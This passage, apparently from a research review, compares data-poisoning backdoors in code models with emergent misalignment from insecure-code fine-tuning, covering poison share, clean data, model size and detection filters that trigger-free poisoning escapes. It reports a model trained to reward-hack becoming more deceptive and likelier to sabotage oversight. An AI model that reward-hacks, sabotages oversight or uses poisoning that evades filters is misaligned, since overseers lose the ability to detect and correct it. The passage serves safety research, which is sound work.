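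Poisoning experiments and emergent misalignment can start from the same vulnerable programs, but the training usually differs in several ways at once. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares emergent misalignment to poisoning whose examples look harmless one by one, and notes that filters designed to find a trigger and a fixed response cannot detect it because it has neither.

| Difference | Typical code poisoning | Insecure-code experiment | Evidence that it matters |
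|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | Often well below 1% of the data, sometimes half | All of the data | Tested with mixtures |
| Clean examples | Usually present | None | Tested, but the type of clean example matters |
| Implied intent | Depends on the prompt, rarely varied | Hidden harm to the user | Tested with the teaching control, with mixed results |
| Duration | From one pass to many | Usually one pass | Tested for insecure code, not for ordinary poison |
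| Model size | Often under 1 billion parameters, up to 32 billion | Clearest above 200 billion | Compared across models, so other causes are possible |
| What researchers measure | The planted flaw and general coding ability | Answers to open questions | Inferred |

The share of bad examples matters, but there is no single safe level. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, and GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the examples were insecure. For bad health advice, 25% was enough. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although no harmful answers had appeared in the tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, by contrast, even 90% insecure code had little effect on answers to plain questions.

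The two studies differed in their questions and grading, and also in the clean data they mixed in. *Conditional misalignment* used ordinary conversations, which resemble the test questions and so directly protect the behaviour being tested, while the other study used secure code, which does not. This would match how clean counterparts keep ordinary backdoors narrow, although neither study compared the two kinds of clean data at the same share.

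Training duration is a less convincing explanation for why most code poisoning stays local. Schreiber and Goldstein made one pass over 5,400 examples. Zhan and colleagues trained for longer, measured by number of examples, to plant their harmful command, yet it almost never appeared without its trigger. But half of their examples showed normal behaviour and their models were much smaller, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duration.

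The kind of bad behaviour may matter too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming problems, a common form of reward hacking. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

That possibility also affects the evidence for local poisoning. Researchers who study poisoned code generators mostly count planted vulnerabilities and measure general coding ability, which wouldn't show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. Tran and colleagues used training data much like that in Betley and colleagues' triggered experiment. But their 32-billion-parameter model is smaller than those in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect, so it may well have stayed normal outside code. Testing this would require asking it questions unrelated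 to code with the trigger present.
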